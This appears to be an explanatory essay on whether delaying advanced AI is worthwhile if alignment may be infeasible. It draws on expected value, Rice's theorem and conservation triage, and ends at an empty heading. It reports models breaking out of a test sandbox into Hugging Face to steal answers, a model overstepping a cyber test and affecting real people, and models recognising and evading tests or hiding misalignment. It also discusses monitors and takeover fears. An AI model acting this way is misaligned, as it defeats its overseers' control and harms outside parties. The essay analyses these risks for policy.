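# Deciding whether to pay for a safety intervention that may prove infeasible

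## The choice: paying for time when the problem may not be solvable

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Nobody yet knows how to do that for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. One possible response is to deliberately delay more capable AI, by pausing or slowing its development, to give safety research more time. A delay would also postpone any benefits of advanced AI, and researchers might use the added time well and still not solve the problem.

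Doctors considering an operation that may not work and conservationists deciding which species to try to save face a similar choice. Both fields have developed concepts for spending on attempts that may be hopeless. How far those concepts apply to AI depends on what a delay would be for and what people are proposing.

### What the added time is for

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes misalignment as a gap between what developers intended and what a system aims at or does. Much of the difficulty is that the gap may not show until the system has more autonomy or capability. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, explained why in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). A capable misaligned system might notice that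 its aims differ from its developers' and conceal this until it no longer needed to. Developers could not then rely on their usual routine of testing for faults and fixing them.

Some misalignment has already been observed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Nobody was hurt, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a group of AI agents with similar misalignment and greater capability could have done catastrophic damage. He feared that such a group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

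In the debate about delay, "catastrophe" usually means that AI systems people cannot control permanently take power from humanity or kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. In a September post that appears in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

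A delay could take several forms. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given capability level gets built in a given territory. A government could temporarily forbid companies to improve their best models, limit the computing power they use for improvement, keep the newest models out of AI research, or let a company proceed only while outside assessors judge its risk acceptable. Most of these options would still allow some progress.

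The delays on offer range from weeks to a decade. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and its alignment work. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The AI Futures Project wants a ten-year delay. Alignment might well be solvable in ten years but not in six weeks, so a claim that "delay would work" means little unless it specifies the length of the delay.

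### Who asked for delay in 2026

The calls grew steadily more demanding over the year. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for governments to regulate AI much as they regulate aircraft, with mandatory testing and the power to block unsafe releases. But he cautioned against going further than the dangers visible at the time justified.

On July 28 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They reasoned that society may need the option to buy time, while competition presses each company and country not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz reprints the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to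 Pace the Frontier*. By one count he quotes, the signatories make up about 4 percent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI arm. Senior people signed at a higher rate, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The AI Futures Project went much further the same month with *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario that it calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, each able to verify the other's compliance, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo thinks a few months are nowhere near enough to solve alignment, and that even ten years would probably be too short for human researchers working alone. He hopes they could first produce vast numbers of trustworthy AI researchers of roughly human ability, which might then finish the work in a few years. If that failed, the governments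 could extend the pause indefinitely. Even so, he told Rodriguez that Plan A carries roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe and that, all things considered, he does not expect anyone to solve these problems in time.

When calls to pause AI began in 2023, Amodei thought they made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period were too weak to show the failures that matter. He had changed his mind by his September essay, which argued that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He was also worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Within hours of the essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all backed him, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's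 most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

At the end of November, Amodei turned the idea into an outline for legislation. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that it includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a halt or pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes people can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

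The same day, Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). They argue for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also warn that solving alignment might not be enough, because even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding.

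### The replies

The most common objection to pausing is China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because the Chinese won't. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) reports that President Trump warned the same month that tighter safety rules could give China an edge. Amodei concedes much of this. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because beyond that, Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies also slows Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to copy or steal. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and the group would prefer an international agreement.

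Other critics distrust the people asking for more time. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" because small companies can't absorb the fixed costs of compliance as large ones can. In September he had dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Anthropic's six weeks partly meet that challenge, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in, but both are very small compared with the delays under discussion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself, especially under the guidance of the company that is winning.

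Other critics think the calls are too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, accused the July letter's drafters of understatement. He says experts disagree over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent, and that if engineers disagreed that way about a bridge, someone would close it at once. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work can make the risk very small. This matters because if careful work can't do that, a short delay followed by more building still ends badly.

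A more practical doubt about Plan A is whether it will happen. Semafor's columnist said it read a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders put aside politics and greed, and Plan A itself gives something like it only a 5 to 20 percent chance. Kokotajlo responded in Axios' *First look* (2026) that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to people who probably won't listen. On the milder proposals, the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House in late September, but VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

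### Expected value and the three cases

These people disagree about how hard alignment is, how much a delay would help, and how much would be lost by waiting. Expected value lets us weigh all three in one comparison. A plan's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 1 in 10 chance of winning 50 dollars has an expected value of 5 dollars, so it is worth buying at 3 dollars but not at 8, whether or not it later wins.

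For a delay, the outcomes depend on which of three possibilities is true.

- In the **easy case**, researchers will solve alignment in time without any delay.
- In the **delay-dependent case**, they will solve it in time only if there is a delay.
- In the **infeasible case**, they will not solve it even with the delay on offer.

Nobody can tell beforehand which of the three cases is true, so each gets a probability, and the probabilities add up to 100 percent. The last definition depends on the length of the delay. For example, a problem that needs eight years of work is infeasible if the delay on offer is one year, but delay-dependent if it is ten years.

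The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates. The easy case has a probability of 40 percent, the delay-dependent case 25 percent and the infeasible case 35 percent. A good outcome now has a value of 100, and a catastrophe now has a value of 0. A good outcome after a delay is worth 95 because it comes later. A catastrophe after a delay is worth 2 because people get some extra years of life first. Never building advanced AI is worth 20 because life goes on, but without the benefits of AI.

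The example simplifies by treating solved alignment as a good outcome and unsolved alignment as a catastrophe, with nothing in between. Altman and Brockman would object to treating solved alignment as a good outcome.

Now compare two plans. One is to build now. The other is to delay and then build whatever happens, even if alignment is still unsolved when the time runs out. (Building only if someone has solved it is a different plan, and it's the one for which the 20 matters most.)

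| Case | Probability | Build now | Delay, then build | Gain from delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 100 | 95 | −5 |
| Delay-dependent | 25% | 0 | 95 | +95 |
| Infeasible | 35% | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| **Expected value** | | **40** | **62.45** | **+22.45** |

Building now succeeds only in the easy case, so its expected value is 0.40 × 100 = 40. Delaying has an expected value of 0.40 × 95 + 0.25 × 95 + 0.35 × 2 = 38 + 23.75 + 0.7 = 62.45. This is much higher, even though there is a 75 percent chance that the delay makes no difference to whether alignment gets solved.

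The last column shows why. In the easy case, the delay loses 5 because everyone waits for something that would have gone well anyway. In the delay-dependent case, it gains 95 by turning a catastrophe into a good outcome. In the infeasible case, it gains only 2 because the catastrophe still comes, but later, and the extra years are worth something to the people who live them.

Because the stakes are so lopsided, the delay is worthwhile even if it is very unlikely to matter. If the easy case stays at 40 percent and probability moves from the delay-dependent case to the infeasible one, delay remains the better choice until the delay-dependent case falls below about 1 percent. Given these stakes, someone who thinks alignment is almost certainly infeasible if it isn't easy could still favour the delay.

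### When delay is expensive

That result depends mostly on how much the delay reduces the value of a good outcome. Suppose a good outcome after the delay is worth 60 instead of 95, perhaps because the delay is long or because much of AI's benefit would come too late for people now alive. The same plan then gives 0.40 × 60 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.35 × 2 = 39.7. Building now still gives 40, so it becomes the slightly better choice. The two options are equal when a good outcome after the delay is worth about 60.5.

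The two versions make the same assumptions about alignment, but in the second, the loss from delay in the easy case rises from 5 to 40, and the gain in the delay-dependent case falls to 60. Delay is now worthwhile only if the delay-dependent case has a probability of at least about 25.5 percent. Its probability is 25 percent, so the delay falls just short of being worthwhile.

Bessent's objection requires an outcome that the three cases leave out, in which alignment would have succeeded without a delay but fails because the delay lets a less careful rival get there first. Suppose the cheap delay carries some chance of letting such a rival cause the catastrophe in a world where alignment would otherwise have been solved. With the invented numbers used here, that risk alone would make building now the better plan only if it exceeded about 37 percent. Whether the real figure is anywhere near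 that depends on China and on what a deal with China could verify.

An expensive delay can be worthwhile under different probabilities. To illustrate one of its proposals, the AI Futures Project supposes that the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent under a regime that makes companies hold back when the risk is too high. Loosely interpreted, these figures give the easy case a probability of 25 percent, the delay-dependent case 35 percent and the infeasible case 40 percent. With these probabilities in the example, building now is worth 25 and even the expensive delay is worth 36.8, although the infeasible case is more likely than before.

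This depends on where the added probability comes from. Starting from the original probabilities, suppose new evidence raises the chance of the infeasible case from 35 to 45 percent. The expensive delay is then worth 33.9, whichever other case the 10 points came from. If they came from the delay-dependent case, building now is still worth 40, so the delay is clearly a mistake. If they came from the easy case, the value of building now drops to 30, and the delay is worth paying for.

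## What it means for alignment to be infeasible

The infeasible case covers every way that alignment could still be unsolved when a delay runs out. People who call alignment infeasible usually have one particular way in mind, and they often don't say which. There are at least four claims they could be making:

- **Impossible in principle:** no method exists for aligning a system more capable than people, so no amount of research will find one.
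- **Too slow:** a method exists, but researchers won't find it before someone builds dangerous AI.
- **Unverifiable:** researchers may succeed in aligning a system, but nobody can confirm that they have.
- **Too costly:** researchers find a method that works, but developers don't use it because it is expensive or makes their products worse.

If alignment is impossible in principle, a delay postpones the catastrophe only for as long as the delay lasts, and the only way to avoid the catastrophe is never to build superintelligence. If alignment research is too slow, a delay is the obvious remedy, provided it is long enough for the research to catch up.

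If alignment is unverifiable, the value of a delay depends heavily on how it is meant to end. Extra time could produce better tests and grounds for confidence. But a government that promised to lift a pause only on proof of safety might never lift it, and in the earlier example, never building was worth only half as much as building now.

If an alignment method is too costly, more research during a delay might make it cheaper. But once the delay ends and companies resume racing, they will have the same reasons as before to leave the method out. A rule requiring every developer to use it might do more good than another year of research.

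### The argument from Rice's theorem

The best-known argument for impossibility comes from the theory of computation:

1. An AI system is a computer program.
2. Whether a program is safe depends on what it does, not on how someone wrote it. Two programs that behave identically are either both safe or both unsafe.
3. Some programs are safe and some are not.
4. For any property that depends only on what programs do, and that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can correctly tell for every program whether it has the property.
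5. Therefore no procedure can tell, for every AI system, whether it is safe.

The fourth premise is Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It rests on Alan Turing's earlier result that no tester can always tell whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever, which is known as the halting problem. If such a tester existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the tester on its own code and does the opposite of whatever the tester predicts. The tester would then be wrong about that program.

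The same trick works for safety. Suppose someone had a perfect safety checker. For any program, they could write a new one that runs the original in a harmless simulation and does something terrible if the simulation finishes. The new program is unsafe exactly when the original stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) credits this construction to Alfonseca and colleagues. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the general proof, which covers any such property of what a program computes.

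The proof is sound, so any objection has to be about how it applies to AI. One objection is that real computers have finite memory, while Turing's proof assumes an unlimited amount. In principle, someone could check a finite machine by going through all its possible states. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, reply that this would take a much larger computer, and checking that computer would take an even larger one. Checking every possible input is no easier. An input of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, has roughly 10^301 possible values, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

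A better objection is that Rice's theorem rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every program. A checker can still be right whenever it gives a verdict if it may answer "don't know" for some programs. The theorem also allows proofs about particular programs, and engineers have proved important properties of some compilers and operating-system kernels.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* adds that running a harmful program on the right input for long enough will expose the harm. But no amount of running can establish that a program is safe, because the harm might come later or on another input. So any finite set of rules that never approves an unsafe program must also reject some safe ones. A developer can accept this because they need only one good system that passes.

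### Building systems that people can check

Melo and colleagues make this reply themselves. They accept the theorem and conclude that developers should stop trying to align arbitrary systems after the fact. Developers could instead start with components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This would give them an unlimited supply of provably aligned systems, but it would exclude many safe systems whose safety nobody can prove.

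The simplest design in the paper is a filter. A separate program, the judge, checks each of the model's outputs and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The system therefore can't produce an output that the judge rejects, whatever happens inside the model. But this guarantee is only as good as the judge. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty, and a program that could recognise every harmful output would already be a large part of a solution to alignment.

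Agents make this harder. A language model that produces a single answer always stops, so the judge always has something to inspect. An agent feeds its outputs back in as new inputs and may run indefinitely, and a guarantee about each answer doesn't cover the whole run. An earlier version of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes forcing the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. That makes it possible in principle to decide whether the agent is aligned, though not necessarily in a reasonable time. The paper also stresses that the agent may still turn out to be misaligned.

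*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* cites a related result by Ray about gates that approve an agent's actions one at a time. Such a gate can enforce a rule only if it can detect, from the record so far, that the agent is still following the rule. "Never email anyone outside the company" is easy to enforce, but "Never help anyone seize power" is much harder because each step might look innocent.

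So the reply defeats the argument for impossibility, but it gives little reason for confidence about the AI that companies are building. Companies train today's leading models on enormous amounts of data rather than assembling them from components with proven properties. Researchers could use a delay to develop systems that people can check, but they might have to start almost from scratch, and the new systems might be much less capable than the ones they were meant to replace. Alignment would then be possible in principle but too slow or too costly.

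Developers may not need a proof that an AI system is aligned. They have no proof that a language model will write grammatical English, but it nearly always does, and most engineering relies on this kind of evidence from past behavior. However, a single failure by a superintelligence might be permanent, whereas a grammatical mistake does almost no harm.

### Yampolskiy's wider case

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has argued for years that people will not be able to control superintelligence. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he agrees that developers could in theory design a particular AI with safety in mind, instead of having to judge whether an arbitrary one is safe, but he doesn't expect most of them to do it. He estimated from attendance at AI conferences that there is at most about a 9 percent chance that the first general AI will come from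 people who designed it for safety from the ground up. That leaves about a 91 percent chance that it will be an arbitrary AI.

This estimate is weak because a handful of companies build the most capable models, and conference attendance is a poor guide to what those companies do. Yampolskiy also expected attempts to copy human brains or simulate evolution to make a safe design less likely, but neither approach produced today's leading models. His underlying worry is more convincing than his estimate, because developers still don't understand much of what training produces. But it concerns what developers will choose to do, so it supports the claim that alignment is too costly without showing that alignment is impossible.

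Yampolskiy also argues that no level of AI discretion gives people both full safety and full control. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. A car under explicit control stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. A car with a little more discretion waits for a safe place. A car that tries to serve the passenger's wishes might guess that they need a toilet and drive to one. A car with full discretion takes the passenger wherever it calculates would do them most good, without waiting for instructions. Giving the car more discretion protects the passenger more from their own mistakes but less from the car's judgement.

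He may be right, but people rarely have both anyway. A patient under anaesthetic has given up control to a surgeon and is usually better off for it. An aligned system's goals could include stopping when told to. The comparison with surgeons does weaken as the gap in ability grows, which is close to Altman and Brockman's worry that even an aligned system might be beyond human control.

Unpredictability is another part of the case for infeasibility. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses theorems by Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave in ways that nobody can fully predict. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that alignment is infeasible. People can predict that a much stronger chess program will beat them even though they can't predict its every move. Similarly, an aligned superintelligence could constantly surprise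 people with its methods while remaining reliable in its goals. Whether developers can produce such a system is a question about training and testing, which can't be settled by these theorems.

### When developers could succeed but won't try

If an alignment method would work but developers refuse to use it because they consider it too costly, is alignment infeasible?

In *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (2007), the philosophers Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood proposed that an outcome is feasible for someone if they would have a reasonable chance of bringing it about if they tried. Feasibility therefore depends on P(success | attempt), the probability of success given a real attempt. This standard is more demanding than bare possibility. Someone with no medical training could conceivably perform a successful heart operation, but the chance is so small that it isn't feasible for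 them.

Suppose a method of alignment has a 60 percent chance of working if all the leading developers seriously adopt it, but the chance that they will is only 10 percent. Ignoring success by luck, the overall chance of alignment is 0.60 × 0.10, or 6 percent. On Brennan and Southwood's account, alignment is feasible here but very unlikely, and calling it infeasible would wrongly excuse the developers for not adopting the method.

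People who can't bring themselves to try are a problem for the account. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets. This person would succeed if they tried to take one, but the aversion stops them from trying. It seems wrong to say that taking a sweet is feasible for them.

A single AI company can try something, as Anthropic's six-week postponement showed, but a chief executive who slowed down for years might lose customers to rivals or be replaced. The attempt in the example also has to come from all the leading developers together. Without a shared authority, the industry may be unable to make a joint attempt, even if each company would be willing to take part. A law or treaty could make one possible.

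A government deciding whether to impose a delay should use the 6 percent in its expected-value calculation, because that is the chance of getting an aligned system. But it also needs to know the two probabilities that are multiplied to get that figure. If the delay raises the method's chance of working from 60 to 80 percent but doesn't affect adoption, the overall chance rises only to 8 percent. A rule that raised the chance of adoption from 10 to 50 percent would increase the overall chance to 30 percent without any further research.

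### How hard alignment looks in 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares are among the best-known pessimists. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They think training produces systems with goals nobody chose, and that developers would get no second chance after the first system powerful enough to take over.

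Even so, they don't think alignment is impossible in principle. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He claims that research is far too slow. MIRI's Technical Governance Team takes a similar position in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). It wants an international halt to frontier AI until the field has "justified confidence" that it can resume without risking catastrophe, and it warns that reaching that confidence might take decades of dedicated research.

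Some researchers at the laboratories are much more hopeful, at least about the next stage. Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* calls alignment "likely to be tractable" for early systems about as capable as human experts. Developers would train a model and then test it for misalignment in many different ways, including studying its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If a test found misalignment, they would look for the cause, rewind the later stages of training and try again. The bet is that half a dozen good tests together would catch any dangerous misalignment at this level of ability, and that a fairly small number of attempts would be enough.

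The essay concedes to the pessimists that probably nobody will understand alignment well enough, soon enough, to predict whether a particular attempt will work. It also acknowledges that repeated testing can select for models that evade the tests. It expects both the training methods and the tests to become unreliable once AI is substantially better than people at reasoning, but expresses the hope that aligned AIs will be able to help with the research by then. So Anthropic and MIRI disagree partly about how hard alignment is and partly about whether to go ahead without being able to verify alignment.

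Both sides can cite the events of 2026. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) had judged the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". The following summer, the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

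Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and three other incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems. The models had engaged in motivated reasoning, and they had been willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both tendencies in the documents it publishes alongside its models, but had not got rid of them. This is awkward for the bumpers plan, which needs developers to fix the problems they find. When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but remarked more often that they were in a test, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real situations.

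Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* still judged it "very unlikely" that the company's models had severe misalignment that was both pervasive and undetected. It gave four arguments, based on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes deliberately designed to go wrong, how it trained the current models, and its tests of them. The report claims no more than "unlikely" on the basis of any one argument. Together they could justify "very unlikely", but only if they don't all share the same weakness. One possible shared weakness, which the report lists among its limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

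In October, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

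Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Even if the reviewers are right that the risk is low, that is little evidence of how hard alignment is. If models are safe because they are weak, they will get less safe as they become more capable, even if their alignment gets no worse.

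How reassuring this is depends on how hard the remaining problem turns out to be. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic looks great if one believes the problems are difficult but within reach of its methods, and that things look grim for everyone if one believes they are far harder than that.

### What would change their minds

Anthropic has said that if attempts to align a model kept failing in consistent ways, it would change its plans and try to explain why alignment didn't seem tractable. A model that passed every test and later turned out to be dangerously misaligned would be even worse news, because Anthropic's plan depends on at least one test catching such misalignment. The 2025 essay reported essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught.

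The METR reviewers' judgement should change as soon as models become capable enough to cause a catastrophe, unless the evidence about the models' alignment has improved by then. Anthropic could strengthen that evidence by showing that its methods reliably find serious misalignment that researchers have deliberately hidden in models.

The pessimists at MIRI are harder to persuade. They expect a misaligned system to behave well while it is weak, so good behaviour from today's models doesn't reassure them much. This makes their view hard to test before the danger arrives, which is a weakness but doesn't make it false. They should become more optimistic if a theory repeatedly and correctly predicted, before training, what goals a system would end up with. A useful and highly capable system with safety properties that people could check would answer Yampolskiy's argument from Rice's theorem, but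 it would not settle his worry about giving up control.

In one kind of experiment that bears on several of these views, a team of researchers secretly trains a model to be misaligned and to hide it, and a second team tries to find out. *Putting up Bumpers* recommends exercises like this. If the second team kept failing, Anthropic would have good reason to doubt its plan, but if the team kept succeeding, Anthropic could be only somewhat more confident, because researchers can build only a few of the many possible kinds of misalignment. The pessimists would also point out that none of the models was smarter than the people examining it. A delay would give researchers time to run many more of these experiments, but only on the models they already have.

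## Triage: ranking efforts by value, chance of success and cost

Triage means allocating scarce resources by expected benefit, which can mean withholding them from cases that look hopeless. When there were too few surgeons in the Crimean War, the Russian surgeon Nikolai Pirogov sorted the wounded into four categories, as *The Life and Work of Nikolai Ivanovich Pirogov (1810-1881)* recounts: those who needed an operation urgently, those who could wait a day or two, those who could still walk and would soon return to their units, and the hopeless, whom he left to the priest and the nurses.

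Open Education Alberta's *Trade‐Offs*, a textbook chapter on conservation, describes a simpler version of triage used on the battlefield. Doctors divided patients into three groups and concentrated on those who would benefit most from treatment. They gave less care to those who would probably survive without it and those who would probably die despite it.

These groups match the three cases for alignment. The easy case is like the soldier who will live without an operation, the delay-dependent case is like the one an operation would save, and the infeasible case is like the one who will die even with an operation. The length of the delay corresponds to the quality of care, since a wound that is fatal in a tent may be survivable in a good hospital.

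A surgeon can examine many patients and sort them into groups, but alignment is a single case, and nobody knows which of the three groups it belongs to. A government therefore has to make one decision about delay that covers all three possibilities, including the one where alignment depends on delay and the one where it is infeasible.

It can still ask which mistake would be worse. Emergency medicine distinguishes under-triage, treating a patient as less urgent than they are, from over-triage, treating them as more urgent. According to *Ethics of Conservation Triage* (Wilson and Law, 2016), hospitals try to minimise under-triage because it kills people, while keeping over-triage low because it wastes resources. In the earlier example where delay loses little, building now would lose 95 in the delay-dependent case, and delaying would lose 5 in the easy case.

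### From wounded soldiers to endangered species

Conservationists took up triage because they have far too little money to save every threatened species. The usual definition, given by Bottrill and colleagues in 2008, is setting priorities for limited resources to get the greatest conservation return relative to the goals. Whoever sets the priorities must explicitly account for the cost, benefit and likelihood of success of each possible action.

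This definition has no "hopeless" group. A species with poor prospects gets less money only if the same money would do more good elsewhere. Bottrill and colleagues worried about opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up, and complained that conservationists rarely report what else they could have achieved with the money spent on expensive or unlikely rescues.

Joseph, Maloney and Possingham (2009), in *Optimal Allocation of Resources among Threatened Species*, turned the idea into a project prioritization protocol for New Zealand. For each project, it calculates:

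priority = (W × B × S) / C

W is the weight of the species, or how much it matters compared with others. A species with no close living relatives might get a higher weight. B is the benefit to the species if the project works, S is the probability that it works, and C is the cost.

The benefit is a difference between two probabilities. *A large-scale application of project prioritization to threatened species investment* (Brazill-Boast, Williams and colleagues, 2018) describes how the Australian state of New South Wales used a version of the protocol for 368 species. Each project's benefit was the species' chance of having a viable population in 100 years if managers carried out the project fully and successfully, minus its chance without any targeted management.

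Officials got these numbers by interviewing 262 experts, and suggested starting points for the chance without management: 0.9 for a vulnerable species, 0.3 for an endangered one and 0.05 for a critically endangered one. Nearly all the projects aimed to raise the chance to 0.95, so the benefit would be 0.05 for the vulnerable species and 0.90 for the critically endangered one. The species closest to extinction therefore have the most to gain, and they drop down the list only if saving them is expensive or unlikely to work.

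The experts estimated the probability of success by asking, for each action in a project, whether managers could carry it out, whether it would control the threat, and whether the species would then recover. Suppose the chance of getting permission to poison predators is 0.9, the chance that the poison reduces their numbers is 0.8, and the chance that the threatened species responds is 0.7. Multiplying these gives a probability of success of about 0.5. The first number corresponds to the chance of adoption in the earlier example of an alignment method that developers might refuse to use.

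The protocol then multiplies the results for all the actions in the project, so a plan with many steps can get a low score even if every step is promising.

### A parrot and a snail

Suppose an agency is considering two projects, one to rescue a much-loved parrot that is nearly extinct and the other to protect an obscure snail.

| | Parrot | Snail |
|---|---|---|
| Weight (W) | 3 | 1 |
| Benefit (B) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
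| Probability of success (S) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Cost (C), in millions of dollars | 5 | 1 |
| **Priority** | **0.108** | **0.54** |

The parrot matters three times as much as the snail and has more to gain, but its rescue will probably fail. Multiplying the first three rows gives 0.54 for both projects, so their expected gains are equal. The snail's project ranks higher because it costs a fifth as much. Even if the parrot's rescue were certain to work, the two projects would only rank equally.

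If the agency has 5 million dollars, it can pay for the parrot project or for five projects like the snail's. The parrot project has an expected gain of 0.54, while the five cheaper projects have a combined expected gain of 2.7. Triage is done to capture this difference, but the agency can capture it only if there are four more projects like the snail's available to fund.

### What ranking has achieved

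Joseph and colleagues tried five ways of ranking 32 species projects in New Zealand. Managers could help substantially more species when the ranking took account of cost and the chance of success than when it used a species' value alone or how threatened it was. The budget covered 16 projects if every species counted equally, but only 11 if more valuable species were given more weight.

These results are forecasts. They show that ranking makes a budget go further if the experts' estimates are about right, but not how many species it has saved.

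New Zealand's government was the first to adopt the protocol. In 2017 it moved to ranking ecosystems and species together, according to the Department of Conservation's *The process for setting priorities*. The department's *BioInvest* page describes the current system, which can rank plans by urgency, feasibility, uniqueness, contribution to the country's biodiversity and likely benefit compared with doing nothing.

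The government also departed from triage to give priority to 50 cherished species, including five species of kiwi, as Cornwall (2018) reports in *The Biggest Bang for the Buck*. According to Groc's *Should Conservationists Allow Some Species to Die Out*, Hugh Possingham, one of the protocol's inventors, had calculated that saving one of them, the North Island brown kiwi, would cost as much as protecting six other threatened species. New Zealanders may well think a kiwi is worth six less famous species, in which case the weights should have reflected that from the beginning.

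### Gerber's study of American spending

The United States had no comparable system when the biologist Leah Gerber studied its spending on endangered species in 2016. In Arizona State University's *A more analytical approach to endangered-species funding would improve recovery* (2016), she said that officials allocated the money ad hoc, with "no general strategy".

In *Conservation triage or injurious neglect in endangered species recovery*, Gerber compared the money each of 1,125 species received with the amount its recovery plan called for, and checked whether its population was growing or shrinking. Carrying out all the plans would have cost $1.21 billion a year, but less than 25 percent of that was being spent on recovery.

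Species with more funding generally did better, but a subset kept declining even though they received at least as much money as their plans called for. Gerber described these plans as "costly yet futile". She explains in *Maximizing conservation investment for recovering endangered species*, her summary of the study in Atlas of Science, that moving the excess funding from the top 50 of these species could erase the funding deficits of up to 182 others without increasing the total budget.

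This is much milder than abandoning the 50 species, because they would lose only the money above what their plans recommended. The word "futile" is also stronger than the evidence supports. A population that shrinks slowly despite heavy spending might have disappeared without it, and the benefit in the formula depends on that comparison. Giving a species its full budget doesn't guarantee recovery, either. The Wildlife Society's *Wildlife funding could better prioritize recovery* reported that the transfer "would save 200 species", which goes well beyond what Gerber found. She told the same outlet that she wasn't arguing for this approach and that society should decide on the criteria.

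### Is the budget really fixed?

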